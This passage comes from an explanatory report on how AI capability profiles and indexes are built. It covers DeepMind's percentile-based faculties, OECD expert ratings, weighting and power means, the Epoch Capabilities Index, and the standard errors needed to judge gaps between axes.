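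Some of the axes also measure abilities other than the one they are named for. Of the 10 points for working memory, 8 are for remembering sounds, images or both. A model that could read only text would score at most 2, even with perfect memory for text. GPT-4 scored 2, all of it from text. Its low score therefore mainly reflects its inability to see or hear, which the visual and auditory axes already measure.

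The points are also coarse, so a model can improve substantially without changing its profile. GPT-5 earned none of the 2 points for visual reasoning, but *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that it scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test, compared with 43.8% for the older GPT-4o and an average of 88.9% for people. GPT-5 also earned full marks in mathematics, so a better model cannot score higher on that axis.

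These scores describe the position in 2025. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Comparing systems with a sample of people

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving people and AI systems the same tests. It criticises earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people. Its axes come from psychology and neuroscience, whereas the 2023 factor analysis of 29 models, also led by Ryan Burnell, derived them from models' scores.

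The researchers call their ten axes faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

Evaluators would test a system on many private tasks for each faculty, in varied formats. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. The system's value on each axis would be the percentage of these people it outperforms. If it did better than 900 out of 1,000 people on the memory tasks, its value for memory would be 90.

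A percentile has a clear meaning, and a 90 for memory is comparable to a 90 for reasoning in that equally few people in the sample did better. Testing other people would change these numbers, though testing another AI system would not. Suppose a system outperforms 50% of adults who finished upper secondary school and 80% of those who did not. In a country where 60% of adults finished, it would be at the 50th percentile of DeepMind's sample but the 62nd percentile of all adults (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80).

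Percentiles also depend on how much people's scores differ. If nearly everyone gets 49 or 50 out of 50 on an easy test, a system that gets 48 is near the bottom, although it made only one or two more mistakes than most people. On a test where human scores are spread evenly from 0 to 50, one or two more mistakes would barely change its percentile.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the people in the sample. It would match at least half on each faculty, but not necessarily the same people each time. In a sample of four, suppose two people have good memories but reason badly, and the other two reason well but have bad memories. A system in the middle on both faculties beats two people at memory and two at reasoning, but nobody at both. If the ten faculties were unrelated, a system exactly at the median on each would beat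 only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be larger, but probably still well below half.

According to Burnell and colleagues, a system at the 99th percentile on each of the ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample across all of them. Few people, if any, could do that. Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from such a result, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

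The framework has no results for real systems yet. The paper's three profiles are hypothetical, and good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. When DeepMind published the framework in March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) also announced a public contest to build the missing tests.

### Levels assigned by experts

Some abilities are hard to test with any set of questions, and experts can consider evidence that no benchmark covers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, used expert judgement for its AI Capability Indicators (2025). Two of the nine axes, manipulation and robotic intelligence, cover physical skills, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out. The other seven are vision; language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge,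 learning and memory.

Each axis has five levels, with short descriptions of what AI systems at each level can do accurately and consistently. Level 5 means full human equivalence. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a group of about 30 AI researchers, psychologists, labour economists and assessment specialists linked benchmark results to human abilities, and 25 other researchers reviewed the work. The experts then chose the level that best described current AI and briefly explained each rating. They put large language models at level 3 for language.

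This format suits policymakers, who can read a description of level 3 and compare it with a job they know. But the levels are ordered by difficulty for AI, with past achievements at the bottom and remaining challenges at the top. So a rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't mean 60% of human ability, and a 3 for language need not be as close to human ability as a 3 for vision.

The ratings also describe the state of the art rather than a single system. The best system for language may be a chatbot, while the best for manipulation may be a robot arm. A radial chart of all nine ratings would therefore show a profile that no single system has.

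The OECD calls its scales a beta version, and its published ratings describe AI as it was in November 2024. Each scale has only five levels, so even a large improvement might not change a rating. When a rating does change, readers need the experts' explanation to tell whether AI has improved or the experts have changed their minds.

### The same test can measure something else in a machine

Tests designed for people have decades of evidence behind them, but all of it comes from people. The main objection to using them for AI is that they may lack measurement invariance. A test has measurement invariance between two groups if test-takers of the same ability have the same chance of each score in either group. Without it, a person and a machine may get the same score but differ in ability.

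Raven's Progressive Matrices is a reasoning test in which each item shows a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker works out which shape completes the pattern. Nearly everyone who takes it can see the shapes clearly, so differences in people's scores mostly reflect differences in reasoning. Language models did worse than most people on the pictures. But Khoja and Hiscott found that the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on text descriptions of the same puzzles, and better than most people.

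Suppose a person and a model can each solve 80% of the puzzles they don't misread. If the person misreads none but the model misreads 30% and fails those, the person will score 80% and the model 56% (0.8 × 0.7). Anyone who assumed the test measured only reasoning would wrongly conclude that the person reasons better.

The text version is not a perfect measure of reasoning either. Whoever writes "three circles, then two circles" has already solved part of the puzzle by picking out the circles as the thing to count. Some of the 15 to 40 points may come from this help. But Khoja and Hiscott have further evidence that perception matters. Enlarging the puzzles in another visual reasoning benchmark, without changing their logic, made models do much worse, though people would hardly notice the difference.

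Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, says that visual puzzles are the main barrier to a perfect reasoning score in the paper's AGI profile. GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4 points for induction, so weak vision may explain part of its shortfall on the reasoning axis.

Hendrycks and colleagues respond to such concerns by testing many narrow abilities separately, so that a strength in one area is less likely to hide a weakness in another. They also accept that abilities depend on each other, and say that tests combining them reflect how intelligence works. That is a fair defence of the total score but a less convincing one of the separate axes, because someone who wants to fix a model's weakness needs to know whether to improve its vision or its reasoning.

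Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind say their framework describes what a system can do, not how it does it. On this view, a machine that completes the same tasks as people has the ability, even if it works quite differently inside. They also recommend testing each faculty in several formats, including text and images, which would help reveal a problem like the one with Raven's matrices.

Their reply works for the tasks in the test, but people usually care about other tasks too. A 40-word vocabulary test is useful because people who know those words tend to know many others and to read well. Such links may not hold for models. For example, Ilić and Gignac expected models' scores to show four abilities like those found in people, but their data did not fit that structure. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how weaknesses in each faculty relate to real-world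 performance.

### Giving people and machines the same conditions

Even a test that measures the same ability in people and AI systems needs comparable conditions, and the proposals disagree about tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and may not be able to separate them. They admit that tools can change what a test measures. For example, a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet. They would therefore at least give the people in the sample the same tools.

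Hendrycks and colleagues regard internet search and very long inputs as workarounds that hide poor memory and a lack of long-term storage. They argue that very long inputs take a lot of computation and do not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Separating a model's own memory from these workarounds is reasonable for someone studying the model itself, but it matters less to an employer, who would not mind if an assistant relied on good notes to remember clients.

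It isn't always obvious which test conditions match a person's. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with people, since they keep their thoughts from one move to the next. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other developers' models, because the standard software is the same for all of them.

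Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the phrase "better than the average human" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort the test allowed.

### From tested groups to the whole world

One way to avoid choosing a particular group is to compare AI with everyone. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, which shares several authors with ADeLe, tries to do this for ADeLe's difficulty scales. The rule of thumb for these scales is that a tenth as many people can solve an item at each higher level. The researchers wanted to check this against the world population, which nobody has tested.

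Researchers collected questions with known human success rates from five sources, including international school tests and a study of British adults. One question gives a formula for walking pace and asks how fast a man called Bernard walks, and 19% of the 15-year-olds who took it got it right. The researchers then asked language models to estimate the percentage of people worldwide who would answer each question correctly, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, illness and other differences.

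The tenfold rule did not hold for most scales. Each added level made the ability to solve an item about 32 times rarer on the volume scale, 5 times rarer for knowledge and 1.7 times rarer for quantitative reasoning. Going from level 1 to level 4 should make that ability 1,000 times rarer, but the estimates imply about 130 times for knowledge and 5 times for quantitative reasoning. If these estimates are right, equal levels on different axes of an ADeLe profile do not represent equally rare abilities. The researchers conclude that current AI compares better with people in knowledge than in other areas.

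For modelling other minds, the estimated number of people able to solve the items rose with level, when it should have fallen. The researchers attribute this to the small number of items.

Researchers tested the method by giving language models the success rate of one subgroup and asking them to estimate the rate among everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points from assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup.

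They helped much less on TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for children aged about 9 to 10 and 13 to 14. Here the subgroups were countries, and the errors were 12 to 16 points. Assuming every country did equally well gave an error of about 13 points. Only two of the five language models had a smaller error, by less than a point.

The method also worked much better for some countries than for others. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.59 in a group dominated by Western and English-speaking countries, but 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. The researchers argue that the method's accuracy depends on cultural distance and does not vary at random. But most people live outside the West, so this is a serious weakness in an estimate for the whole world.

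Language models also give very different estimates of how the world's population would perform. On ICAR, DeepSeek-V3.1's estimates were on average 17 points away from the participants' actual success rates, and Grok 3's were 34 points away. Some gap is expected, since most participants were students and most lived in the United States. But these averages imply that the two models' estimates differ from each other by at least 17 points on average, and there are no worldwide results to show which model is closer.

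Human samples of ordinary size also cannot fix the top of a scale, where the strongest models now are, because they rarely include anyone who can solve the hardest items. If one person in 10,000 can solve an item, a random sample of 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of containing nobody who can (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). An item that only one person in a million can solve would almost always give the same result, although a hundred times fewer people can solve it.

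Results for children are also hard to extend to adults. Pupils of 13 or 14 may have studied a topic the month before, while their parents may have forgotten it or use it every day at work. A model that outscores those pupils on TIMSS questions can't be compared with adults until adults have been tested too.

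## How should scores be combined into one axis or one index?

An axis of a capability profile usually combines several test scores, and an index combines a whole profile into one number. To build either, someone has to decide which scores belong together, how to put them on a common scale, how much weight to give each one, which kind of average to take, and how to handle tests that some models never took. Careful people can make these choices differently and get different model rankings from the same scores.

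### Which scores belong together

Which benchmarks to combine depends on what the combined number is for. If an axis stands for one capability, its benchmarks should rank models in mostly the same order, because each is meant to measure the same thing. An index of overall usefulness can include benchmarks that rank models differently, just as a cost-of-living index includes both rent and bread.

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) starts with 18 capabilities. As in ADeLe, language models rated how much of each capability every test item requires. The two raters, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, disagreed about two capabilities, so the researchers dropped those. They merged the other 16 into eight groups, combining capabilities whose demands tended to rise and fall together from item to item. Hard items usually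 require several capabilities at once, which leaves little evidence for telling those capabilities apart. Prunty and colleagues point out that merged capabilities can still be conceptually distinct. A set of items that separated them better might support more axes.

Artificial Analysis groups tests by kind of work instead. Its Intelligence Index has four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. These names are easy to understand, but the categories overlap. Coding and science each include a test in which the model works at a command line, and together these two tests make up a quarter of the index. A model that is good with a command line therefore gains in both categories.

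### A common scale

Even percentages sometimes need correcting before they can be combined. Besides the usual correction for guessing, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes one for faulty problems. Epoch AI found errors in 40% of the original FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, so it treats 60% as full marks, and a raw score of 30% becomes 50%. This is fair only if models fail all the faulty problems.

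Equal percentages on two benchmarks need not mean equal capability, even after such corrections. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. A model at about 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index should score roughly 50% on either one. Above and below that level, the expected scores differ:

| Level on the index | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
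|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Two models can be exactly as good at ARC-AGI's puzzles and WeirdML's machine learning tasks as their general level predicts, and still look uneven on a chart of percentages. A model at 140 on the index would look worse at puzzles than at machine learning, and a model at 150 would look better at puzzles. This happens because ARC-AGI scores climb faster around this level. A model needs to gain about 13 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points on WeirdML.

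A plain average also implicitly gives more weight to axes with more widely spread scores. On the ATLAS charts, scores vary about three times as much for retrieval as for code. When those two axes are averaged, a lead of one standard deviation adds 14.3 points if it is on retrieval but only 4.5 if it is on code. Dividing each score by its axis's standard deviation would make the two leads count equally, but the result would then depend on which other models were in the table.

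Some tests don't produce percentages. For AA-Briefcase, its business-project test, Artificial Analysis compares models' work in pairs and calculates Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. It then converts each rating to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000, so a lead of 100 rating points is worth 5 percentage points. Dividing by 1,000 instead would make the same lead count twice as much without changing the test's official weight.

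### Weights

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the weights in version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index:

| Category | Benchmark | Task | Items | Share of index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 91 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Work across several business apps | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 100 | 5% |
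| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work at a command line | 70 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research problems in physics | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 3,000 | 10% for accuracy, 5% for not making up answers |
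| General | HLE-Diamond | Expert questions | 1,000 | 10% |

Each category counts for 25%, so a subject's weight depends on how the company drew the categories. If it had split science into two categories and given each of the five 20%, science would have counted for 40%. Individual items also have very different weights. A model that always solves one more CritPt problem gains 0.25 points on the index, while one more correct fact on AA-Omniscience adds about 0.003 points for accuracy.

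Equal weights can suit a general audience but still be wrong for a particular reader. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of models, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category. With equal weights, its total is 26.0. A firm that gave knowledge work 70% and the other categories 10% each would get a total of 34.8. A laboratory that gave the 70% to science instead would get 18.2.

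Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular professions. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, each capability's weight depends on how often it appears in real tasks in that field. In the finance and accounting index, multi-step knowledge work gets 30% of the weight and business knowledge gets 25%.

Frequency is a reasonable guide to weights, but it is incomplete because people may do the most important part of their job only occasionally. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six fields how important their work activities were and how much time they spent on them. Checking work ranked third in importance among 18 activities but took those who chose it only 10.2 hours a week, while using a computer took 15.7 hours and ranked lower. For each of their five main activities, the employees also chose the five capabilities a robot helper would need most and divided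 100 points among them. People know their own work well, but they can overlook abilities they use without thinking. The employees seldom chose object permanence, which is knowing that things continue to exist when out of sight. An AI system might lack this ability, even though employers can take it for granted in adults.

Even when a statistical model sets the weights, a subject can count for more simply because more benchmarks test it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves could nearly double its weight without adding any new answers. Similarly, if school mathematics had ten benchmarks and medicine had one, just because mathematics problems are easy to mark, mathematics could outweigh medicine.

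### Which mean

Suppose model A scores 90, 90 and 30 on three capabilities, and model B scores 70, 70 and 66. Which is better overall depends on the mean:

| Way of combining | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | **70** | 68.7 |
| Geometric mean | 62.4 | **68.6** |
| Harmonic mean | 54 | **68.6** |
| Minimum | 30 | **66** |

In the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, a point gained on one capability makes up for a point lost on another, so A's 40-point lead across the first two outweighs its 36-point deficit on the third. The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. Doubling one score makes up for halving another, so low scores reduce the result more than they do in the arithmetic mean. The harmonic mean is three divided by the sum of 1/90, 1/90 and 1/30, and low scores reduce it even more. Similarly, a car that drives three equal stretches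 at 90, 90 and 30 kilometres an hour averages 54, because it spends most of its time on the slow one. The minimum is just the lowest score, so raising the other scores doesn't change it.

All four belong to one family, the power means:

((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. A scores higher than B under the arithmetic mean, but a small reduction in p, to below about 0.8, puts B ahead.

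Choosing a mean involves deciding whether strength in one capability can make up for weakness in another. A company that needs only the first two capabilities, or already has another system for the third, can let strength in those two make up for weakness in the third and choose A. If every job needs all three, B is probably the better choice.

The choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of mean. If the third test is multiple choice with four options, correcting for guessing lowers A's 30 to 6.7 and B's 66 to 54.7. B then leads even on the arithmetic mean, by 64.9 to 62.2. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. In the AGI profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so a geometric mean would reduce its overall score from 57% to 0%, and GPT-4 would also score 0%.

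### Can a strong skill make up for a weak one?

*Law of the Weakest Link*, by Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), tests how skills combine. Its benchmark, CrossEval, has 1,400 prompts, with 100 for each of seven single skills and 100 for each of seven pairs. The single skills are English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, recognising images, using tools and handling long inputs. One prompt that tests a pair asks whether rainfall in Tokyo has risen or fallen over the past ten years, which requires searching the web and reasoning about the figures. Language models graded the answers, using human-rated answers to the same prompt as examples.

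The researchers obtained 58 combined-skill scores from 17 models. Of these, 38 were lower than both of the model's single-skill scores. The other 20 were between the two, but closer to the lower one. In further experiments, the researchers used instructions to improve particular skills. Improving the weaker skill of a pair raised the combined score substantially, while changing the stronger one often made little difference.

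These results are evidence against using the arithmetic mean for tasks that require both skills. No type of mean could have predicted the 38 lowest scores, because a mean is never lower than the smallest number in it. Multiplying the scores would fit better, as it does for items made of many easy steps. If a task has two independent steps with success rates of 80% and 70%, the success rate for the whole task is 56%.

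However, the combined prompts may just have been harder. Every set had the same proportions of easy, medium and hard prompts, but the researchers defined these levels separately for each skill or pair, so a hard coding prompt and a hard prompt for coding with reasoning may not be equally hard. The pair of Spanish and reasoning gives a fairer comparison with reasoning alone, because its prompts are translations of the reasoning prompts. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may combine skills better.

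Prunty and colleagues leave the degree of compensation adjustable. Their suitability score for an activity, from a report of August 2026, is a weighted power mean:

suitability = (w₁θ₁ᵖ + … + wₙθₙᵖ)^(1/p)

Here θ is a system's level on a capability, w is that capability's weight for the activity, and the weights sum to 1. An employer who thinks one weakness would ruin the work can choose a low p. The default is the geometric mean.

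This default helps when capabilities have no common unit, because changing the unit of one scale doesn't change the ranking. Suppose the third test in the earlier example had been out of 50, so that A got 15 and B got 33. A's lead on the arithmetic mean would grow from 1.3 points to 7.3, but B would still be 10% ahead on the geometric mean. This independence from units is useful for Prunty and colleagues' scales, because they do not assume that a high level of working memory equals a high level of social understanding. The ranking still depends on how the levels within a scale are spaced.

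They applied the method to six systems from Google and OpenAI. With the default settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable system for all 18 activities. When they varied p widely, it stayed first for all of them except administrative work, where another system led at an extreme setting. The choice of mean matters little when one system is ahead on nearly everything, but much more when two systems have different strengths, like A and B.

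The scores do not measure how likely a system is to do a job successfully, because employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the work required. Language might be very important to a receptionist's job without the job requiring great skill at it, and a system far better at language than the job needs would still get extra credit. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend the scores for choosing which uses to pilot, but not as a substitute for the pilot.

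### Missing results

Leaving out model A's worst test raises its average from 70 to 90. Averaging only the available results therefore rewards omitting low scores, and developers can choose which results to publish.

One way to handle missing scores is to include only models with complete results, but Zhu had to set aside 325 of 421 configurations to do so. Artificial Analysis avoids most gaps by running the tests itself, which is fairer but expensive. Missing scores can also be estimated from similar models, though this works best when the gaps are random, and they often aren't. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined 62 systems and found estimates of training compute for all 35 with open weights but only 8 of the 27 closed ones. Measurements of how long a task each system can complete existed for 26 of the closed systems and none of the open ones. Only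 seven systems had both. Filling these gaps with typical values would mean guessing about closed systems from open ones, or the reverse.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links models

The Epoch Capabilities Index can place two models on one scale even if they have never taken the same test. It uses the formula

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope and σ is again the logistic function. The main difference from ordinary item response theory is that a whole benchmark counts as one item. Ho and colleagues chose this because results on individual questions are often unavailable.

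Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a harder one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The model is then one unit above the easy benchmark and one below the harder one, so the benchmarks are two units apart. A new model has taken only the harder benchmark and scored 73%, so it is one unit above that benchmark, three above the easy one and two above the old model. The formula predicts that it would score 95% on the easy benchmark.

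A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% is little help in estimating how far the model's capability is from the benchmark's difficulty. In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version, which estimates a range of plausible values for each model and benchmark.

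These links let evaluators compare models from different years even when no single benchmark can separate all of them. WinoGrande, an older test of everyday common sense, can't separate today's good models because they all do very well on it. FrontierMath has the opposite problem, since the early GPT models would all have scored zero. Epoch AI used benchmarks of intermediate difficulty to connect the two, so it could compare how long each leading model stayed on top of its index. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months.

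Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index predicts an outside measure, the time horizon estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship between the index and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models with known horizons, then tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variance. GPQA scores alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but with only about ten models.

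This is good evidence that the index captures more than the quirks of its benchmarks, although newer models tend to do better on both measures. Nobody can repeat the test the same way with the current index, because Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons among the 59 benchmarks.

### One number or four

One number can't fully describe a model, since a model can be good at some things and bad at others. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, but they tried a single number because it was the simplest approach and they wanted to see whether it would be informative. It predicted most scores fairly well, explaining 81% of the variance on average for benchmarks with more than 40 results. The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini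 models did better.

Epoch AI accepts that a highly specialised model may have a low index despite being very capable in its own field, so it publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model with 160 overall. These indexes show which models are unusually strong in a field, but they can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics or at software engineering, because Epoch AI scales all of them to rise at the same overall pace.

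In 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI built a version of the index with four axes and included groups of people as test-takers. The axes are fluid intelligence (mainly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI puzzles and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale cannot rank people above models on one test and below them on the other. On the scientific axis, the best models scored higher than every human group, including committees of experts. On fluid intelligence, they probably scored higher than average people but lower than experts.

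The four-axis version predicted held-out scores better than a single axis did. However, only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that a new release in a model family tends to be better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs disagreed with the other six about where some people and models belonged on the agentic axis. Nobody had run the newest models on the older tests, so their positions on the axis for those tests came from the assumptions.

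In the four-axis model, strength on one axis can also make up for weakness on another. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, which would be closer to the CrossEval results, but the calculation did not converge. The data may be too sparse to show which rule is right.

### Values that shift

A model's value on the Epoch index is an estimate that depends on other models' results. Model capabilities and benchmark difficulties are estimated together, so a new model's results can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and therefore the estimated capability of every model that took it. Epoch AI acknowledges that values may shift slightly even for models with no new results. To keep the numbers familiar, it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but those two models' capabilities are still uncertain. If new results suggest that GPT-5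 is better than previously thought, both fixed values stay the same and the other models' values change.

Artificial Analysis has less of this problem. Its weights are fixed within a version, and it freezes each model's Elo rating for AA-Briefcase when the model joins the index, so later models don't change earlier totals. But the company changes the tests when models master them. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 replaced three widely used benchmarks and that GPT-5.2 led with 51. In version 4.1.1, Claude Opus 5 led with 63, but Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that new grading models had raised scores slightly. The 12-point difference therefore doesn't measure the progress between those two models. Artificial Analysis' index is easier to check and better for comparing current models, while Epoch AI's is better for comparisons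 over several years.

New benchmarks can change what the Epoch index measures, which is a problem for comparisons over several years. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that if many new hard benchmarks test coding, a model especially good at coding will appear to pull ahead in general capability. Epoch AI tries to collect varied benchmarks, but developers and benchmark makers tend to concentrate on the same skills at the same time.

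### The size and speed of gains

Comparing the sizes of two models' improvements requires a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of capability, as every degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. Benchmark percentages don't provide this, because a model might go from 10% to 30% by learning one trick that solves many similar problems, and then need several major advances to reach 40%. Elo ratings have a clear meaning, because a given lead corresponds to fixed odds of winning, but those odds don't measure how much more capable the stronger model is. For example, a model that wins 99.9% of coding contests against another is not a thousand times better at coding.

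The units of the Epoch index come from the logistic function. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Epoch AI says that "in theory" a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability* argues that other curves can fit the scores equally well and would space the models differently, though the broad picture would probably stay the same. The order of the models is therefore more reliable than the exact distances between them.

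Costa shows how much the choice of scale can matter. He compared six models' scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and calculated a slope for how the gaps between models changed, where 1 means they stayed the same size. The gaps barely changed on the logistic scale (0.98), grew by about a third with plain percentages (1.31) and roughly doubled with logarithms of the scores (1.98). Six models are too few for a precise slope, but all three slopes come from the same scores, so the differences between them are due to the scale.

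Time horizons have real units, but hours of work are not obviously units of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. That increase is larger in minutes than all previous progress in AI combined, but it is only about 1.3 doublings. *General capability* favors a scale closer to doublings because the time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty, but it doesn't claim that this is the true scale of capability.

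Claims that progress has sped up are vulnerable to the same problem. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. But their method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none, so they recommend using it only to flag possible changes for further investigation.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares the index with other measures, including METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics index, both of which also sped up around 2024. *General capability* suggests that the agreement may come from a shared flaw. Many new tests of reasoning appeared at about the same time as models trained to reason, and these tests separated models more sharply than older ones, so steady progress could look faster on all three measures. WeirdML, which has a gentle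 slope, showed no acceleration. This fits the explanation, but one benchmark is too little evidence to confirm it.

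## When is the shape of a profile real, and what should be reported with it?

The reason to publish a profile instead of a single index is its shape. If a model scores 80 in mathematics and 70 in law, readers will conclude that it is better at mathematics. This can be wrong even if both averages are correct, because the model may have been lucky on the mathematics items or the law items may have been harder. Luck is easier to deal with than a difference in difficulty, because an evaluator can calculate how large a gap luck is likely to produce.

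### Gaps that chance can produce

Suppose a model answers 70 of the 100 items on an axis correctly. On another 100 items of the same kind, it would probably get a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the proportion of correct answers and n is the number of items. Here it is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points. The difference between two such axes has a larger standard error, √(4.6² + 4.6²) or 6.5 points, because luck affects both scores. Chance alone produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time, so at the usual 95% level the gap must be more than about 13 points.

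Adding items to an axis reduces its standard error slowly. Each axis would need about 650 items to distinguish a 5-point gap from chance. The combinatorics axis in the charts by Zheng and colleagues has 11 items, so a model that solves about half of them has a standard error of 15 points.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. For a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. ISED warns that another model that gets 87 right might therefore be no better.

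When two models have answered the same items, though, one can be clearly better even if their intervals overlap. Suppose one model solves 80 of 100 items and another solves 70. Their intervals are 71% to 87% and 60% to 78%. If the first model solved 12 items that the second failed, and the second solved only 2 that the first failed, the standard error of the difference is 3.6 points, compared with 6.1 if they had answered separate sets of items. The 10-point lead is therefore unlikely to be luck. Comparisons between two axes usually don't get this smaller standard error because each axis has its own items.

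The standard error is larger when items come in groups. If a benchmark asks five questions about each document, a model that misreads one document may get all five wrong. The usual correction multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of items in a group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. With five items per group and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples. The standard error for 100 items rises from 4.6 to 7.9 points, and the gap needed between two axes rises from 13 to 22.

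Running the same items again removes only the variation between runs. Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *L2-Bench*, a benchmark of language-teaching tasks, use this formula:

standard error² = (variance between tasks + variance between runs / k) / N

where k is the number of runs and N is the number of tasks. With three runs, differences between tasks made up 85% to 92% of the total variance. Even infinitely many further runs would therefore have lowered the standard error by no more than about 8%. A hundred items run three times are much less informative than 300 different items.

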